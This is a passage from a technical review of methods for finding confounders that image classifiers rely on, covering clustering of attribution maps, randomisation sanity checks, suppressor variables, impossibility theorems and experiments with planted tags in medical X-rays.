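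They first tried this with a planted confounder. For each digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, they coloured 20% of that digit's images and trained a separate network. The maps separated clearly for six of the ten networks. Five of those six relied heavily on the colour, and their accuracy fell below 30% when every test image was coloured. The sixth, for the digit 1, was much less affected. The network for the digit 8 also tended to mistake coloured digits for an 8, but its maps barely separated. SpRAy therefore missed a confounder that the network relied on, even in a very simple dataset.

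Anders and colleagues then ranked the ImageNet classes by τ, using maps from a VGG-16 network. To check the ranking, they themselves judged whether the 20 highest classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones each contained a likely confounder. Within the top 20, classes with higher scores were more likely to contain one. Among the random classes and the bottom 20, the ranking did little better than chance, and some of the lowest-ranked classes also contained likely confounders. Anders and colleagues call a high score an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour. Their results support using the score to decide which classes to inspect first, but they don't justify skipping classes with low scores.

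"Laptop" stood out in the ranking because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures. They showed the same laptop, computer-generated from the same angle on a white background, with different patterns on the lid. In other classes, the researchers found:

- a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks
- two watermarks on pictures of cartons, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right
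- mannequin heads in pictures of stoles (a kind of shawl)
- a grey border and a watermark on pictures of mountain bikes.

A distinct cluster does not prove that the model relies on what the maps highlight. Anders and colleagues pasted some of these features into every validation image and measured the accuracy of a network fine-tuned on 100 of the classes. Adding a jigsaw cutting pattern made accuracy collapse. Adding the garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, which surprised them because it had high relevance in that cluster's maps. This may be because the watermark raises the truck score of a picture that already shows a truck, but is too weak to make the network classify other pictures as trucks. Removing the watermark from the original truck pictures would test this more directly.

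Searching for unusual images instead of unusual maps may not work as well. Anders and colleagues added a small patch to a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in another dataset, CIFAR-10, and searched the network's internal activations for outliers. The AUROC for finding the patched pictures was about 0.5, which is chance. It was 1.0 when they instead added the patch to pictures of other things and labelled those as aeroplanes. These were easier to find because a ship labelled "aeroplane" is an obvious outlier, while a patched aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane.

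### Very small groups and complex features

Delzer and Bender gave SpRAy a much harder task in their 2026 reproducibility study. They used it to label which images contained the confounder, because several methods for correcting a model need such labels. They trained small networks on five datasets:

- Squares: synthetic images in which the brightness of a small square determines the class and the brightness of the background is the confounder.
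- Smiling: the portraits with a watermark that is usually bolder when the person smiles.
- Blond: portraits sorted by hair colour, with gender as the confounder.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of healthy or cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose images have different colour casts.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of development, with size as the confounder.

The first four datasets had 1,000 images each for training and validation. In the symmetric version, 490 of the 500 images in each class followed the usual pairing of label and confounder, and 10 broke it. SpRAy had to find those 10. The counts below follow from the published group sizes and label accuracies.

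| Dataset (symmetric version) | Rare images in the first class | Rare images in the second class |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | 10 of 10 found, none wrongly included | 9 of 10 found, 2 wrongly included |
| Smiling | 6 of 10 found, 24 wrongly included | 7 of 10 found, 5 wrongly included |
| Camelyon17 | no usable labels | 8 of 10 found, 3 wrongly included |
| Blond | no usable labels | no usable labels |

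In the asymmetric version, one class had equal numbers of images with and without the confounder, and only the other class had a group of 10 images. SpRAy again did very well on Squares, but it gave no usable labels for Smiling or Blond. On Follicles, which had only one version, it labeled 63% to 97% of the images correctly, depending on the group.

Delzer and Bender give several reasons for the failures. Gender affects many features of a face, such as hairstyle, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the maps do not form neat clusters. The watermark was present in every portrait and varied continuously in strength, unlike the horse tag, which is either there or not. Ten images may also be too few and too varied to form a cluster.

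Group size does not explain all of these results. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, SpRAy found 9 of the 10 rare images in one class and wrongly included only 2 others. In the other class, which had 250 images from each hospital, only 71% and 65% of its labels were correct, where guessing would give about 50%. Another possible explanation for the Blond result is that those networks seem to have relied less on their confounder. Their worst-group accuracy was about 40%, compared with 1% for the asymmetric Smiling network. But that does not explain SpRAy's failure on asymmetric Smiling, where the network relied heavily on the watermark.

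Some clusters reflected features that the researchers had not planned to study. A few Camelyon17 images had a black bar across part of the picture, and by chance all of them were in the healthy-tissue class. SpRAy grouped these images together instead of separating the two hospitals. In Blond, it often grouped portraits by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these as distractions, which makes sense if the aim is to label a known confounder. A reviewer looking for unknown confounders might find the black bar useful, but would still have to test whether the network relied on it.

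Labelling every image correctly is also harder than discovering a confounder. A reviewer looking at a cluster of 12 Smiling images would probably notice something if 7 of them had an unusually faint watermark. The pattern would be much harder to notice in the cluster of 30, since only 6 of those images belonged there.

The more serious concern for discovery is that the researchers knew what the confounder was while they tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvalues and clustering algorithms, and sometimes labelled clusters by hand. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could get the same results. Such a reviewer has no obvious way to tell which of many possible clusterings is useful. The networks were also small and trained from scratch on 800 images, so the label accuracies may not carry over to large pretrained models.

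### Confounders that move around the image

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best if the confounder stays in the same place. Suppose a watermark in one corner covers four cells of a 20 × 20 map, each with a score of 1, and the rest of the map is blank. A second map with the watermark in the same corner is at distance 0 from the first. If the watermark is in another corner, eight cells differ by 1, so the distance is √8, or about 2.8. A blank map differs in only four cells, so its distance is √4 = 2. By this measure, the first map is more similar to a map with no watermark than to one with the watermark in another corner.

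Larger cells help with small shifts but not with a watermark that can appear in any corner. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, expect SpRAy to produce a separate cluster for each of the watermark's positions. The horse tag may be a mild example of this, since SpRAy put it in one cluster for portrait photographs and another for landscape ones.

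Hinns and Martens propose comparing maps by what they highlight instead of where. A second model, which performs segmentation, divides each image into named parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". For each part i, they average the attribution scores over its pixels:

āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) × Σ (Mᵢ ⊙ A),

where A is the attribution map, Mᵢ is a grid with 1 for pixels in the part and 0 elsewhere, and Zᵢ is the number of pixels in the part. They then drop the sign of the average. The result is a Segment Attribution Table, with one row for each part, which also records its size and position. A watermark gets the same name wherever it appears, so it is easy to combine the tables from many images.

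There are two ways to combine a part's scores across images. Relative aggregation averages them over only the images that contain the part, while absolute aggregation averages over all images and counts the score as zero where the part is missing. Suppose 20 of 100 horse photographs have a tag with an average score of 0.10, and the horse's body scores 0.03 in all 100. Relative aggregation ranks the tag (0.10) above the body (0.03), but absolute aggregation lowers the tag's score to 0.02, which puts it below the body. Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding a confounder that appears in only a few images.

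Hinns and Martens planted a confounder by putting watermarks in random corners of ImageNet zebra pictures, then trained networks to tell zebras from horses. In one of their combined tables, the watermark has an average score of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. They report that the tables can reveal a confounder even when it affects few images and makes little difference to accuracy.

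They also trained two networks to recognise actions such as climbing, diving and fishing. The training photographs mostly showed each action in its typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing. For the second network, they included some photographs from other settings and used random cropping and flipping. In the second network's tables for the three actions they examined, the person had more weight, and rock, water and sea generally had less. But the person was the highest-scoring part in only one of the six tables, so the second network still seemed to rely strongly on the surroundings.

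The tables depend on the segmentation model as well as the attribution map. In one experiment, Hinns and Martens had ChatGPT suggest 12 characteristic parts for each class, then edited the lists. A search restricted to such a list would have no row for a watermark that nobody had thought to include. The segmentation model can also choose the parts itself, but it still has to detect the confounder and give it a recognisable name. It might have no name for a band of padding, and a colour cast over the whole image is not a separate part. Segmentation can also inflate the agreement between attribution methods. Six methods ranked the parts of chihuahuas similarly, but Hinns and Martens note that parts missing from an image automatically ranked last.

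A reviewer can also run SpRAy on attribution scores from inside the network. If one channel responds to lettering, its total relevance over all positions will be similar wherever the watermark is. Internal scores can also help separate features that overlap in the image, such as texture and colour. In the ImageNet study, Anders and colleagues found that simple features such as a border separated best at the input, while the maps for "swimming trunks" separated best in an intermediate layer. However, a reviewer usually doesn't know in advance which layer to use, and maps from deep layers are harder to interpret.

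### Deciding whether a cluster is legitimate

Clustering can show that a model treats some images differently from others, but not whether the difference is a problem. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct clusters contained ordinary pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which Anders and colleagues considered a confounder. A reviewer who assumed the most distinct cluster was the faulty one would have been wrong.

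People could also reasonably disagree about whether some clusters show artefacts. Anders and colleagues treat the cutting pattern in jigsaw pictures as an artefact, but they acknowledge that in many of them it is the only feature that defines the class. Arguably, a network should use that pattern to recognise a jigsaw puzzle.

One way to make these judgements less subjective is to ask several people, as Singla and Feizi did for Salient ImageNet. Their crowd workers cast 5,800 votes in total, on features inside the network instead of clusters of maps. Voting this way takes far less work than inspecting a map for every image, because each vote applies to a feature that appears in many images.

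Judging the follicle images takes specialist knowledge. The correct way to tell a growing follicle from one at the primordial (earliest) stage is to look at the layers of cells around it. Growing follicles tend to be larger, but Delzer and Bender explain that size is not a valid criterion. A reviewer who didn't know this could see nothing wrong with a cluster of large follicles that the network had labelled "growing".

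## How far a map reflects what the model computes

A reviewer who judges a map, or a cluster of maps, assumes that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. This holds only if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model computes. A map can look sensible without being faithful. An edge detector, for example, marks sharp changes of brightness in a picture and has no access to the classifier. Given a photograph of a bird, it outlines the bird, and a person could easily mistake the result for an explanation of the answer "bird".

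### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed comparing a trained network's map of an image with the map from a network with random weights. The random network has learned nothing, so the two maps should differ. An edge detector would fail this test because its output depends only on the image. If a method gives nearly the same map for both networks, the map can't depend much on what the trained network learned, so it won't help anyone find a confounder that the network picked up in training.

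The researchers replaced the weights in stages, starting with the layers nearest the output. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, this took 17 stages. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when layers were given random weights. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Their maps hardly changed no matter how many layers had random weights. This fits the earlier mathematical argument that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image. Grad-CAM's pass was less clear-cut, because on Inception v3 its maps and those of guided backpropagation were among the least changed by one measure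 of visual similarity (SSIM).

In the integrated gradients map of one photograph, the bird was still recognisable after several stages of weight randomisation, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the scores almost immediately, and the rank correlation with signs included fell to about zero.

The outline remains because integrated gradients, with a black baseline, behave much like the gradient multiplied by the input. Suppose a white tag has a pixel value of 1 and the dark lung has a value of 0.1. A network with random weights, never trained on an X-ray, might have a gradient of −0.5 at the tag and 0.5 at the lung. The products are −0.5 and 0.05, so a map of absolute values shows the tag ten times as bright as the lung. A reviewer can check for this by making the same map for a randomised copy of the network. If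 the tag is just as bright there, its brightness in the original map is not evidence that the classifier relies on it.

### A task on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of these verdicts depend on the images. Each MNIST digit is alone on an empty background, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The two networks' maps could then match even if the method were perfectly faithful. ImageNet photographs could have a similar effect, because many show one centred object.

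In causal terms, the task is a confounder in the strict sense, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images it is tested on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore propose to compare maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) × P(t | x),

where S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, S(x; M′) is the map for a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The 2018 test is the special case in which t is the usual task for those images.

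They then designed tasks for which the correct map was known. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso mattered for the label. That network was about 77% accurate. In the maps they show, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlight the object that decides the label and leave out the other. For a random network, both methods highlight both photographs.

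This undermines the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. An X-ray with a hospital tag is also more like the paired photographs than like a single digit, because it contains two things and the reviewer wants to know which one the network uses. However, the evidence consists mainly of example maps, and Yona and Greenfeld tested only these two methods. They accept that nobody should debug a model with a method whose maps don't depend on it, but they worry that the test, once corrected for the task, may be so easy to pass that it can't separate good methods from bad ones.

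### Why random noise passes

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a sharper problem with ranking methods by this test. When they covered image regions in order of importance, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect on the network's output better than gradients or integrated gradients did. In the randomisation test, guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods. (One of the co-authors is Lapuschkin, who used LRP to find the copyright tag on the horse photographs.)

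Part of the explanation is that the test rewards noise. For two maps A and B, one factor in SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores in a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. If the maps are identical, the covariance is also 1 and the factor is 2.01/2.01 = 1. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and the factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise every time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may owe some of their success to this.

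A faithful method can also do badly when the top layers are randomised, because the bottom layers stay intact. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of g can make the output depend on it. Binder and colleagues kept a VGG-16 network intact up to layer 12 and randomised the rest. In their LRP maps, the surface of a lake and an area of grass were unimportant both before and after randomisation. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carry information around the randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated. Since the network had not changed very much, a faithful map should not have either.

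Binder and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that integrated gradients pass the test if the signs are kept. Guided backpropagation's success at predicting the effect of covering a region doesn't prove that its maps reflect what the model computes. Covering regions creates unnatural images, although Binder and colleagues reduced this problem by using patches from a blurred copy. Most image classifiers also tend to rely on edges, so a method that marks edges might do well for many networks without revealing much about any particular one.

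### Use of the test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the randomisation test, but more cautiously. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, along with a newer version that averages results over noisy copies of each image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, and repeats the original conclusion about guided backpropagation.

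*Playing the network backward* (2026) replaces SSIM with rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. Noisy maps still score well, since two maps of unrelated noise also have a rank correlation of about zero.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomisation test as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and reports a poor result for one of its own methods, SplitLRP. Randomising the weights of the last three fully connected layers of a VGG-16 left the rank correlation between the old and new maps at about 1.00. That might have been enough to reject the method in 2018, but since Binder and colleagues' objections it is a reason to look further, for example by randomising the lower layers as well. A map that barely changes after full randomisation is still a strong warning for a reviewer, but a change in the map is only weak evidence that it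 reflects what the model computes.

### A region that matters but is unrelated to the label

Even a faithful map can highlight a region that contains no information about the label. Suppose the overall brightness of an X-ray varies with the exposure, which has nothing to do with disease. Region A, in the lung, has the value d + n, where d is 1 for a diseased patient and 0 for a healthy one, and n is the effect of the exposure. Region B, in the background, has the value n. The best classifier computes

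A − B = (d + n) − n = d

and is always right. Region B is useless for diagnosis on its own, but the classifier needs it to correct region A.

For a diseased patient with n = 3, A = 4 and B = 3. The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives 4 for A and −3 for B, and covering each region with black gives the same values. If the map shows absolute values, the background is as bright as the lung, or nearly so, and a reviewer could easily conclude that the classifier has learned a confounder.

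Statisticians call region B a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that suppressors are common in real data. In photographs, they could include lighting, weather, or an object that partly covers the one of interest. In a more realistic version of the example, the noise in the two regions is only correlated, and the best linear classifier gives B a weight of

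−c × s_A/s_B

for every unit of weight on A, where c is the correlation and s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of the noise. If c = 0.9 and the noise in A is twice as strong as in B, the weight on the irrelevant region is 1.8 times the weight on the relevant one.

Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the statistical association property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the label. They report that gradients, LRP, LIME and integrated gradients all lack this property, and conclude that such methods can't reliably answer questions about confounding. The usual tests of faithfulness don't expose the problem, because removing a feature that isn't associated with the label can still make the classifier less accurate, so a map that highlights that feature scores well.

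But it is arguable whether the map is wrong. The score is A − B, so changing B alone would change it, as the map correctly shows. The mistake is to infer that an irrelevant region with a high value on the map must be a confounder. Haufe and colleagues question even the phrase "using a feature" here. Across real patients, B rises and falls with the exposure but the output does not, because A moves with B.

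An edit test doesn't distinguish the two cases either. For a healthy patient with n = 3, the score is 3 − 3 = 0. Blackening the background raises the score to 3 − 0 = 3 and changes the answer to "diseased", just as pasting in a tag might. The reviewer also needs to check the training data. The hospital tag is far more common on diseased images than on healthy ones, while the background in region B would have the same average brightness in both groups. This comparison is simple for a tag or a grey level, but much harder if the reviewer cannot say what feature of the region the network is using.

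Haufe and colleagues favour methods that take the data into account, such as the Pattern approach, which relates the output of a linear model to each input separately. In the example, the output is d, which is correlated with A but not with B, so B gets a score of zero. Newer versions extend the idea to nonlinear models. These methods better identify which regions are informative about the disease, but they can hide a weakness in the classifier. If another hospital blackens the background of its X-rays, B will always be 0 and the classifier will compute d + n. It will then classify a healthy patient with a high exposure as diseased. B is a suppressor, not a confounder, but a reviewer may still want to know that the classifier depends on it.

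### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the narrower question of whether a reviewer can tell from a feature's attribution score how the output would respond if that feature changed. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

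Suppose a model f has one input, the brightness of a tag, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Any attribution method that satisfies completeness must give this input a score of f(1) − f(0), so the score doesn't depend on how f behaves between 0 and 1.

| How the output changes as brightness goes from 0 to 1 | Attribution score | Effect of a small change near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output changes |
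| Rises to 1 by the halfway point, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Falls from 0 to −1, then returns to 0 | 0 | Output changes |

The output may or may not respond to small changes in the tag, whether the score is 1 or 0.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose a reviewer uses the score to decide between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output does not react to this feature" and "the output reacts by at least this much". Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a reaction when there is one, and specificity is the probability of correctly finding none, each for the model on which the reviewer does worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

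sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A coin toss reaches the same limit, with 0.5 for each.

The proof needs two main assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the small range of changes the reviewer is asking about, as a black image normally does. The set of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent. Under these assumptions, one can construct a model with any chosen behaviour near the image and any chosen attribution score. This only requires changing how the model behaves somewhere between the image and the baseline.

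This is a worst-case result, so the score alone gives no guarantee, but it might be more reliable for the networks people train in practice than for the ones in the proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of the image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attribution scores could identify the pixels to which the output was most sensitive. Integrated gradients and SHAP did about as well as guessing. So did plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which the main theorem does not cover. On tabular data, such as credit records, the three methods outside the theorem sometimes did much better.

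The image experiment differs considerably from the search for a hospital tag. A tag covers many pixels, and the reviewer wants to know what happens when all of them disappear, not when one becomes slightly darker. The theorem doesn't apply if the baseline is the same X-ray with the tag painted out, because the change in question is then the change from the baseline to the image. But someone has to suspect the tag already to choose this baseline, and running the network on the two images measures the tag's effect without any map.

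Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, and n random changes of up to δ are made to one pixel, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five changes give a 92% chance. For ten pixels together, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of changes at roughly 20,000, because it grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A reviewer who already suspects a tag can avoid nearly all of this work, since there is one obvious change to try. Without a suspected confounder, brute force is impractical for a whole image.

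### Better maps without better models

Reviewers usually expect a model to fail on new data if its map highlights the wrong region. *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) tested this expectation by training networks to ignore the wrong regions. If bad maps and poor generalisation have the same cause, correcting one should usually improve the other.

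Two sets of chest X-rays were built to contain a strong confounder. The first combined images from two collections, PadChest and NIH ChestX-ray8, for recognising an enlarged heart. In its 5,542 training images, 90% of the patients with an enlarged heart came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy patients came from NIH. The second used 2,696 training images from the RSNA pneumonia collection, with 90% of the pneumonia cases taken in one view (front to back or back to front). Both test sets reversed the correlation, so a network that relied on the confounder would do badly.

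The researchers marked the region the network was supposed to use. For the heart task, this was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. For pneumonia, it was the boxes that experts had drawn around the affected areas. They then compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

- Masked: train on images in which the pixels outside the region are shuffled.
- ActDiff: penalise differences between the network's internal features for the normal image and the shuffled one.
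- Adversarial: train a second network to tell those internal features apart, and train the classifier to prevent it.
- GradMask and RRR: penalise large gradients outside the region.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance. Overlap is the area shared by the marked region and the brightest part of the integrated gradients map, divided by the total area the two cover.

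| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Ordinary, no confounder in the data | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.10 |

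For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68, but the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. One passage in the paper describes this change as a minor increase, but the table and the conclusion report a drop. GradMask raised the overlap to 0.08, close to the 0.10 of the network trained without the confounder, but its predictions were no better than chance.

The heart results look more favourable because ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUROC and the maps' overlap with the marked region. However, the gains in AUROC were small compared with the variation between training runs. ActDiff's maps overlapped more with the marked region than those of the network trained without the confounder (0.58 against 0.42), although ActDiff's AUROC was much lower (0.73 against 0.93).

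One likely reason is that these confounders affect the whole image. A different hospital or view also changes the part inside the circle or the boxes, so a network can stop using the shoulders and detect the same confounder in the chest. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not remove confounders inside the marked region. The overlap score is also crude. For pneumonia, it was only 0.10 even for the network trained without the confounder.

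The relationship between attribution and predictions was much closer in a synthetic dataset with a local confounder. The task was to tell images with one cross from images with two, and during training a small box in the bottom left or right corner indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner. Ordinary training produced an AUROC of 0, which means the network relied entirely on the box. Most of the methods that moved attribution away from the box also improved the predictions.

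The Masked networks were an exception. Shuffling had destroyed the box in every training image, so they could not learn it as a shortcut. They generalised well, but their maps still highlighted the box. Viviano and colleagues suggest that filters learned inside the marked region can respond to similar shapes outside it. If so, the box might affect the score slightly without determining the model's answer, and a reviewer would be wrong to reject the network because of its map.

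These results make a bad map weaker evidence of a bad model, especially when a reviewer reduces the map to an overlap score and the confounder could be anywhere in the image. They matter less when a reviewer notices a bright tag and then edits it out. Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small medical datasets with unusually large differences between training and test data.

### Agreement with radiologists

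Medical researchers also commonly judge maps by their overlap with a marked region. One benchmark compared seven attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, with radiologists on 668 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others independently outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. Grad-CAM with a DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination.

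Averaged over the ten findings, the overlap between Grad-CAM's maps and the reference outlines was 24% lower than the second group of radiologists achieved. The gap was 29% on a more lenient measure, which counted only whether the brightest point fell inside the outline. The maps did worst on small findings and complicated shapes, and the gap in overlap for lung lesions was 76%. Grad-CAM's coarse 14 × 14 grid probably contributes, since each cell covered about 143 pixels in each direction on original images that were usually about 2,000 pixels wide.

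The researchers who ran the benchmark point out that low overlap could mean the network used the wrong region and the map showed this accurately, the network used the right region but the map was wrong, or both were wrong.

High overlap is also ambiguous because the heart is in nearly the same place in every frontal chest X-ray. A method that always highlighted that area would agree quite well with the outlines of an enlarged heart, whatever the network had learned. Human outlines are themselves inexact, and even for an enlarged heart, the radiologists' average overlap with the reference was only 0.72.

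The network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, very well (AUROC 0.969), but the average overlap was 0.163 and the map's brightest point fell on a device only 35.5% of the time. Tubes are thin, so a coarse map would often miss them. But a network can also predict devices from other signs. Another classifier seemed to predict them from fluid around the lungs when the PRISM editor removed the devices and left the fluid. A faithful map of such a network would highlight the fluid and therefore disagree with the radiologists.

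*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tests fidelity separately from localisation. It reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers of a network and measures how much the maps change, then shuffles the pixels of the test images and measures the change again. These tests share the weaknesses of the 2018 checks, including giving noisy maps better scores, but they don't depend on which regions a person thinks the network should use.

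## Experiments in which the reviewer is not told about the confounder

A reviewer has to suspect a tag before they can edit it out or compare the image with a tag-free baseline. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps, or other explanations computed after training, would alert a reviewer who suspects nothing. They imagined an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis, ready for use in a hospital, and is not told that it relies on a hospital tag.

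In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), researchers trained a network on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network's attribution maps highlighted the backgrounds, but the researchers knew which region to check. People who were shown the maps did not convincingly reject the network.

### The planted tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo and colleagues used three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age categories, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They planted a confounder in the training images of a single class. The confounder was a tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand task, for example, they added the tag to the pre-puberty images.

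A planted confounder is useful only if the network learns it, so the researchers checked each network's spurious score. They counted networks that scored above 0.85 as spurious and those below 0.1 as normal. They trained five networks of each kind from different random starting weights and averaged the results.

### Three comparisons between maps

They made maps with input gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared them using SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests. By their rule of thumb, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. They defined three measures:

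- Known-signal detection compares a spurious network's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. High scores are good.
- Cause for concern compares the maps that a spurious network and a normal network give for the same untagged image. A high score is bad, because the spurious network's map would then look normal.
- False alarm compares the two networks' maps of the same tagged image. A high score is bad here too, because the normal network's map would look like that of a network that relies on the tag.

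A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal network's map of a tagged image with the ideal tag-only map. The variant is easier to interpret because two maps of a tagged hand could look alike just because both highlight the bones. The table gives the results for the tag in the hand task.

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
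| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal network against the tag-only map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

A reviewer who already suspects the tag and looks at tagged images should therefore see it in the maps. However, the normal networks' maps also highlighted the tag to some extent. In the dog task, a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network relied on it, because similarity to the tag-only map was 0.71 to 0.88 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for networks that did not. With plain gradients, the normal networks even scored higher (0.76 against 0.71).

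The ideal map is questionable because a network with a high spurious score may also use the bones. A faithful map would then highlight both the bones and the confounder, so some of the shortfall from a score of 1 may not be an error in the map.

The blurred background was much harder to detect. Known-signal detection in the hand task was 0.13 to 0.21, so the maps failed even for a reviewer who knew about the blur. Another table in the paper's appendix lists 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

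### What a cause-for-concern score of 0.37 means

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe. But for three of the four methods, the maps of normal and spurious networks differed on untagged hands, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. Only guided backpropagation, at 0.75, gave maps that looked much the same.

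The tag may not be the cause of that difference, because two networks trained on identical data from different starting weights can also produce different maps. If two normal networks typically had a similarity of 0.37, the tag would have added no visible difference. If they typically had a similarity of 0.80, the tag would have changed the maps a great deal. The published tables do not compare normal networks with each other, although five networks of each kind were available.

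Even a large difference would only help someone who has both networks. The engineer has only one, so if its maps of untagged knees look somewhat scattered, she can't tell whether that is normal for this task. She could train another network for comparison. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) and its successor, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), both use a reference network trained on data balanced for an attribute such as sex. But someone has to choose the attribute, which again requires suspecting a particular confounder.

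The conclusion may well be right, but these scores are not good evidence for it, because they measure whether two sets of maps differ, while the engineer has to judge whether one set looks wrong.

### Concepts and training images instead of maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't highlight regions. One was TCAV, which measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hands with a tag, and trains a simple linear classifier to separate their internal features from those of other images. The classifier's weights give a direction v in the network's feature space, and the sensitivity of the score S_c to the concept is

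∇ₕS_c · v,

where h is the list of internal features. A large positive value means that moving the features towards "tagged" raises the score.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, but it did not detect the blur. An engineer who does not know about the confounder cannot test for it by name. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, they found no significant difference between normal and spurious networks, though this does not show that there was none. An extension called ACE finds candidate concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in its own segment in only 25% of the images tested and did not work for stripes or blur.

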